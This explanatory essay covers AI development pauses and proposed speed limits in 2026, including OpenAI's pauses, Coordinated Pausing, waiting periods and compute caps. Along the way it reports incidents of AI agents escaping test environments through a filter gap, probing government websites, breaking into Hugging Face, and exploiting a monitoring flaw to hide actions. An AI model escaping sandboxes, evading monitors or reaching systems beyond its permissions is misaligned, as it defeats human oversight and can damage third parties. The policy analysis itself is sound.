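OpenAI stopped parts of its AI development three times between August and October 2026. On 19 August, the day after the company explained the second stop, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a Formula One race under caution, when drivers have to slow down, queue behind the safety car and stay in order. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the leading companies might be holding back because they didn't like what they were seeing in their newest models.

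Siegler also took "pacing" to mean what a pace car does, although the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July did not mention one. Neither did OpenAI when it described its own slowdown as pacing in August. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect, mainly because AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down.

He also listed explanations a cynic might give: the companies wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or had run out of computing power. OpenAI's explanation fits the details better. Each pause followed a particular test result or security failure, and a company that was only short of computing power would be unlikely to add monitoring that, by OpenAI's estimate, uses about 20% as much of it as the work being monitored.

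### Astra and the August pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules first published in December 2023. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

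OpenAI itself decided to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release.

OpenAI lifted the halt in stages, letting each piece of work restart once engineers had moved it to a secure enough environment. They moved safety research first. On 18 August a large part of the work on Astra had still not restarted.

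That day, OpenAI disclosed a second pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During those two weeks, engineers strengthened the company's research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The pause had already ended. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked when it had begun.

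OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, although it had made them more urgent. Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

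The safeguards included a kind of race control for OpenAI's own experiments. Automated detectors examine what a model is doing and are supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alarms, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system, in place by November, that could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

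### The September pause

On 20 September an AI agent in training was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, which OpenAI had given it instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the system that filters requests for web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to carry out.

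The monitoring worked better than the filter. It raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received the alarm three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today, 2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

OpenAI nevertheless stopped the training run, then extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. The public could still use ChatGPT, and businesses could build on OpenAI's released models. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company would resume "only when we are confident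 that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and another in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, without internet access. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour. The wider pause lasted between six and eleven days, since OpenAI decided on it some time between 20 and 25 September.

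People count these pauses differently, which is understandable because OpenAI stopped different activities at different times and never stopped everything. Condon called the September pause OpenAI's second, after one in July. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, the company had halted research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it then reviewed the runs one by one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress published before the September pause, concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had instituted "any formal pause", but also said that both had paused training.

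### Looking for race control

OpenAI, a competitor, began and ended each of its pauses itself, whereas a Formula One race director has no car in the race. In August it did follow a written rule, its Preparedness Framework, which according to Axios required it to slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. But OpenAI had written that rule, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that the company was rewriting the framework. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause before it ever had to keep it.

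The US government came closest to being an outside authority. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give officials early access to their most capable models. Lawfare reported in October that this access could begin up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government had already held back Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the Center for American Progress called the result a secret, de facto licensing system.

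These powers mostly affected the release of models, whereas OpenAI's pauses concerned training and internal use. The government acted more like the inspectors who check a racing car before it may compete than like a race director who slows a race under way. When officials briefed some companies in early August, Axios found that companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would see the models or what level of national risk would matter. The administration kept the framework secret, and opponents sued to make it public. The framework also exempted Chinese open models, so it did not bind every competitor.

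President Trump showed no wish to act as race director. In late September, while OpenAI's most advanced training was paused, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Some members of Congress wanted more control over AI. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

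Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed another authority in July, a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler. Such a body could be as independent as a race director if the companies did not control it. But its tests would slow development only if developers agreed to stop when a model failed, or if a government made them stop.

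In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and to advocate for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

No rival had to slow down when OpenAI did. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary and cited its 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two Axios reporters wrote that OpenAI had been the one to "blink first".

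Anthropic did restrict some of its work after accidents of its own. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped from badly configured test environments and reached real systems on the internet. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Each company therefore chose how much to slow down, and did so after failures in its own systems or tests. In a race, by contrast, officials send out a safety car after a crash, and every driver has to slow down, including those not involved.

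OpenAI also decided for itself that the danger had passed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. Reuters reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

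OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An outside authority could check these documents. Without such an authority, a developer would approve its own argument, as OpenAI had done before the agent reached the chatbot.

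OpenAI's pauses were more like pit stops than safety car periods. In a pit stop, a team decides when its own car comes in and goes back out, while the other cars keep racing. A driver loses less ground in a pit stop when the whole field is going slowly, which suggests why a company making repairs would want its rivals to slow down.

### What a lone stop costs

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, meaning the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. The table shows how different ways of slowing down affect that lead.

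| | Leader's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
| The leader stops for three months and the follower doesn't | Three months |
| Both stop for three months | Six months |
| Both work at half speed for a year | Six months at full speed |
| A safety car closes up the field | Almost nothing |

When the leader is six months ahead and both work at half speed, the follower needs twelve months to cover the distance between them. The lead seems safer, as it does under a virtual safety car, but it returns to six months once both are back at full speed.

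A real safety car would let the follower almost catch up. Siegler probably did not mean to propose that, since he was mainly interested in how everyone slows down and nobody overtakes.

OpenAI's pauses were short by comparison, at two weeks in summer and at most eleven days in autumn, or at most 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work on those days, a six-month lead would have shrunk by less than a month, but a developer only three weeks ahead would have lost its lead. Holding back the largest training run may have delayed OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

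A pause can also set a developer back by less than its full length, because researchers can still design better methods and test them in small experiments while large training runs are on hold. If the leader in the example made a third of its usual progress this way during a three-month stop, its lead would fall to four months instead of three. This would make it more attractive for a developer to pause alone, but it also creates a risk. *Coordinated Pausing* describes how a developer might combine all its stored improvements when large-scale training resumed, and its models' abilities could jump before anyone was ready.

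### The Coordinated Pausing proposal

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI wrote that paper in 2023. Their five-step scheme is the closest anyone has come to designing a caution period for AI.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use and publishes no related research.
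3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with help from outside experts.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

OpenAI did much of this with Astra. After its tests raised an alarm, OpenAI stopped some of the work and added safeguards before restarting. But other developers did not have to stop, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models.

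A shared pause would have needed a definition of "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models' design, size, training data or computing power, but leave the exact measure to later research. If OpenAI's discovery about Astra had triggered such a pause, Anthropic might have argued that its Mythos models were built differently, although they too were unusually good at finding software flaws.

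The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who ends it.

| Version | Who checks that developers stop | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers, who can claim penalties | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
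| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

OpenAI's pauses fit the voluntary version, which Alaga and Schuett liked least because nobody can make a developer comply. They thought a common auditor was the most promising option in the near term, and that governments should eventually require developers by law to test their models and pause. An auditor or regulator would correspond to Formula One's race director. Hassabis's standards body could become a common auditor if the developers also promised to stop when it told them to.

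The scheme would give developers a reason to help one another with safety, because one company's failed test would interrupt everyone's work. Safety researchers would also have time to study a dangerous model instead of theorising about one. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no evidence yet supports these benefits, because nobody has tried the scheme.

Competition law is the main legal obstacle. European Union law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement to stop developing a product could break both laws, and American courts might not accept the defence that it was good for the public. Each developer could reduce the risk by promising to pause without discussing the promise with its rivals, or an auditor could pass on the warnings so that competitors never spoke. But a company that can't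 discuss a pause with its rivals will be less confident that they will stop, so it will have more reason to keep going.

Contracts are also hard to enforce. A developer on the verge of a very profitable model might break its promise and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting penalties as a share of revenue, or having cloud companies cut off the computing power of a developer that refuses to stop. The second idea looks awkward in 2026 because Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, would be cutting off companies they partly own. Siegler points out that both are big investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

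Developers could also cheat in less obvious ways. They might train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or release a different version from the one evaluators had examined. (The GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 was not identical to the one outside evaluators had tested.) A leading company might exaggerate a danger to hold back its competitors, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. Formula One had a similar problem when Piquet crashed deliberately in Singapore. Alaga and Schuett hope that open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make such tricks too risky.

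In 2023 they also thought the fear that China would catch up during American pauses was overblown. They expected the pauses to be short and export controls to hold Chinese companies back. They believed those companies also had less incentive to build frontier models, because they feared punishment by the Communist Party. That last argument is much less convincing now, given the success of DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors. The argument that pauses would be short is weaker too, because if the American lead were only four months, a three-month pause by American companies alone would use up most of it.

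Support for the idea has grown since 2023. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The word "lawful" suggests the company is still worried about competition law. OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries, Forlini reported.

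Part of the auditing system now exists. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to serve as the common auditor, ARC Evals, which has since changed its name to METR. It is among the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let in during the autumn of 2026, so it can examine two of the leading developers and publish what it finds. This access does not give it the power to stop one of them because of a discovery at the other.

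## Speed limits: waiting periods and caps on research compute

Unlike a safety car, a speed limit applies even when nothing has gone wrong, and drivers know it in advance. Two proposals in late 2026 called for similar numerical limits on AI. Dario Amodei wanted the law to require a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model, wanted to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

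The phrase "speed limit" had already appeared in debates about AI, with two meanings. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that a company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if it made the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic later wrote much the same exception into its own policy.

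The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses "speed limit" for a limit that nobody has to enact. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of self-driving cars have to wait for failures on real roads before they can learn from them, and how people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. If the outside world slows AI this much, a legal limit would rarely make a difference. Amodei doubted that it would.

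### Why Amodei changed his mind

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models were misbehaving in ways researchers could examine, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

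That explains why laboratory research would gain more from a slowdown now. It is a less convincing argument against slowing down earlier, because Amodei also wants time for the public to debate how people should use AI. Legislators and regulators could have used that time in 2023 too, whatever that year's models could do.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if the break-in had happened to it.

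He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

The first step was for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Without them, nobody could verify that a company claiming to go slowly was doing so. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

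The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some agreements would be legally difficult without government support. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

None of this meant halting training, and he expected progress would "still seem fast". He did not specify in the essay what pace would be too fast.

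### Five principles and a number

Amodei supplied a number on 30 November, in the sequel. By then Anthropic had let in its first evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed on their hotline for AI incidents. Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
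2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement.
5. The law paces the frontier by, in words that Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match.

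He also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points, which set Amodei apart from the companies that had spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI.

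The fourth principle depends on where ordinary automation ends. AI companies have used models for years to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, an AI might design its successor, which would design the next, without any human intervening or understanding the result. Amodei thought that AI could not yet do this but might soon, and that no company should let it.

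He draws the line between the two with a waiting period. In the passage Lifland quotes, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the chain reaction.

During the wait, a company could still sell the new model, and the wording seems to allow its use in safety research. Employees could not use it to work on future models' capabilities, and would presumably go back to its predecessor for that work. That could affect a large part of the business, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

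A waiting period also limits how often a model can help build a better one, which then helps build the next. If each model has to wait 60 days before it can help, there can be at most six of these steps in a year. A 90-day wait allows four and a 14-day wait allows 26. Companies could still make improvements every day, as Samuel Hammond expects them to, but the AI making them would always be at least as old as the waiting period.

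Anthropic began with the shortest of these waiting periods. As an experiment, it promised not to use any model that advances the frontier to do capabilities research for 14 days after training. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) cites Reuters as pointing out that this was far shorter than the wait Amodei wanted to make law.

### How much time a wait buys

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated how much total delay a 14-day wait per model generation might produce. He supposed that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, which gives 84 days, or less than three months. He considered even this generous, because there might be fewer than six generations left.

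The same calculation gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 days for a 90-day wait. These are upper limits because the calculation treats the whole wait as lost time, when researchers would keep working with the previous model.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and researchers must wait 60 days to use it. In those 60 days, they do with the old model what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays their work by only 20 days. In general, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is how many times faster the new model makes the work.

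| Wait for each model | Delay over six generations if all work stops | If work continues and each new model is 1.5 times as fast | If each new model is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 270 days |

The last two columns assume that a model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If companies learned to build one every 20 days, a 60-day rule would leave their researchers using AI three generations old. If each generation made research 1.5 times faster, they would work at less than a third of the speed the newest model allowed. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, which is when Amodei most wants it to.

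More elaborate modelling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because research continued with an AI model only slightly behind the newest.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. Since both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, their agreement does not show that the model is right.

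Lifland also made the favourable assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones. Even the favourable estimate falls well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. Gould and Bostock's 126 days are about a third of a year.

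A waiting period could also shrink the leader's lead if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does. Suppose a law imposed a 60-day wait on such models, and a follower finished an equally good model 30 days after the leader. The follower's model would not advance the frontier, so its researchers could use it immediately, 30 days before the leader's researchers could use theirs. The speed limit would then close up the field, as a safety car does. To keep the leader in front, the law would have to cover every model above a certain level, whoever built it first.

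### The six-week delay

Anthropic's second concession was to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not a response to an accident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment.

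*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead. But Lifland estimated that the pause would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, although he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect.

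Amodei was thinking of what one company might lose to its rivals, while Lifland was thinking of when anyone would reach a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's other research also continued during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January may produce a better model than a November run would have.

Shareholders gave no sign of expecting the delay to be expensive. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what shareholders expected.

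### A car in fog

Häggström objected to slowing down without stopping. After the September essay, he had asked readers to imagine driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that they could hardly see their own hands. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

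How well the comparison works depends on how thick the fog is. On a dry road, with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 65 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, 59 from 85 and 26 from 50. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead is therefore safe at 50 but not at 85, and one who can't see past the steering wheel isn't safe at any of these speeds.

Amodei's argument for pacing assumes that developers will get some advance warning, because problems show up in today's models before the models are capable of causing a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports him, since it was alarming but did little damage. But the next warning might come with more capable agents, or a model might behave well until it no longer had to. Lifland and his colleagues do not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in just a year or two.

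Amodei argues against stopping because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him a personal interest in medical progress. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

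Häggström replies on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He therefore faults Anthropic for asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days while committing itself to only 14. His position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who doubted that most technologies are races, wrote against it in November.

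If Häggström is right about the danger, the 14-day trial is far from adequate, but it could still be useful as practice. Anthropic will learn which tasks count as capabilities research and how its employees manage without the newest model, and a regulator would need to know both. Lifland, who also wants much more than 14 days, welcomed the trial partly for this reason.

### Four ways to slow down

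In early August, about a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described, roughly in order of difficulty, four measures the American government could impose.

The simplest speed limit is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power for inference (running existing models), and only for outside customers. They would keep earning money but could not train any models.

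A second measure leaves some room for research. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including better models. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. To avoid relying on that distinction, the proposal would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to share the benefit with its competitors.

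Alternatively, a rule could make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after an AI finishes training before using it in their research. That is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's waiting period. The public might then get a model well before its developer could use it for research, which would ease the worry that companies keep their best AI to themselves. People who expect no sudden acceleration might accept such a rule because they think it would hardly slow anything down.

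The most ambitious measure limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government might allow at most a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month from each company. If three companies ran that risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was "enormously high", noting that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But in its example, going at full speed carried a 75% chance of AI taking over.

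A limit on risk would slow companies down only when going fast was unsafe. But it relies on assessors' opinions. Companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder but give officials less to argue about. A corrupt official could still ignore a violation, but somebody checking the figures would be more likely to notice.

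### The 15% cap

In November the group focused on computing power. Larsen and Dean proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use it and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for monitoring misuse and 4% for other research. Most of the rest is idle. The government, or the companies themselves, would limit the capabilities share. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid acceleration they expect from AI improving itself, by about a year.

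Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. In the model, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research computing power, so cutting the capabilities share from 64% to 15% reduces the speed to the square root of 15/64, or about 48% of its previous level. Progress that would have taken a year then takes slightly more than two.

This depends on how much computing power the companies have. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company has four times as much after a year, and 15% of that equals 60% of what it had at the start. The company would then have nearly as many chips working on capabilities as before the cap, so a regulator who wanted to hold the speed down would have to keep lowering the percentage.

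The estimate also assumes that companies can't get around the rule. A company might pay another firm to produce training data, or train its models on customers' conversations, so that computing power counted as customer service helped to improve its AI. The August proposal would forbid both. Many experiments improve both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean count them all as capabilities research, but acknowledge that there are many borderline cases and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

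They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

A cap on research compute resembles Formula One's virtual safety car because it slows everyone at once. Unlike the virtual safety car, which sets the same minimum time for every driver, a cap limits research compute to the same percentage at every company.

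Suppose company A has two million chips and company B has one million, and each uses 64% of its chips for capabilities research. Company C also has one million chips but uses only 30% of them for that research.

| | Chips on capabilities research before | After a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,280,000 | 300,000 |
| Company B | 640,000 | 150,000 |
| Company C | 300,000 | 150,000 |

A still has twice as many research chips as B, but C, which used to have fewer than half as many as B, now has the same number as B. A company that already devoted most of its chips to customers would gain on one that had prioritized research, so the cap could change the companies' order, which a virtual safety car is designed to preserve.

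Enforcement would also be harder than in Formula One, where everyone agrees on what counts as a lap. An auditor would have to judge what each job on a chip was for. Audited figures could still be useful without a cap, because a company that said it was slowing down could use them to prove it to its rivals.

The AI Futures Project's two kinds of speed limit slow AI progress at different times. Capping research at a fixed share of computing power gains most of the extra time early, while AI is relatively weak. An age limit on the AI that does research slows progress only a little at first, but more as AI improves. The group would prefer to have the extra time late, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research, but it also worries that a government that waits for the right moment may miss it.

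### Slowing China from America

The usual objection to American limits is that they would let China win. The AI Futures Project replies that the limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy or steal.

In August the group estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. These estimates imply that China's progress depends heavily on copying. If China is six months behind and would need a year to catch up alone, its progress must slow to half its present speed when there is nothing new to copy.

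The group adds that American companies could not yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing to build a superhuman AI might therefore give China the chance to steal it soon after. If American companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. And if China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

That last step requires the US government to notice in time, which would be difficult if China's best models were secret. The estimate of a year also depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, and they would have good reason to rely on it less. Still, the argument weakens Scott Bessent's claim that America can't slow down because China won't, though it allows for a slowdown of about a year at most. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than any American lead, and that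 would probably require an agreement with China. He disagrees with Amodei, whose November essay he reads as implying that a domestic slowdown would be enough.

### Who would enforce the limit

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted in September that Amodei was sincere but didn't want him to choose the rules. Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He agreed with Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do much more with the powers it already had.

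He was particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicted that evaluators paid a fifth of an Anthropic salary would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators paid a full one would depend on the industry's own funders. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who complained that METR, the first evaluator, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

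Karpf overstated his case when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay had called for governments to make other companies accept evaluators. The November essay went further and proposed licensed testers and a government able to block training. These proposals address the complaint about authority better than the one about money. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, but somebody would still have to pay the evaluators enough to stay independent.

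It is also unclear whether the rules would serve Amodei's interests. A waiting period or a research cap would burden companies at the frontier most, including Anthropic. But if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead for longer, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning.

Vice President JD Vance was also suspicious, telling reporters on 14 September that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the companies might be hiding. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules. President Trump was more dismissive. He blamed the warnings on unnamed negative forces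 and said what they predicted would never happen, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report on both men's remarks.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump took a different approach and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of supervision. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

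The accord sets no speed limit and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The outside auditor resembles one of Amodei's embedded evaluators. But if the auditor finds a problem, the company's own board is responsible for getting it fixed, and no official can order the company to slow down.

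The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and the text allows for later laws. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggested he saw little need for more.

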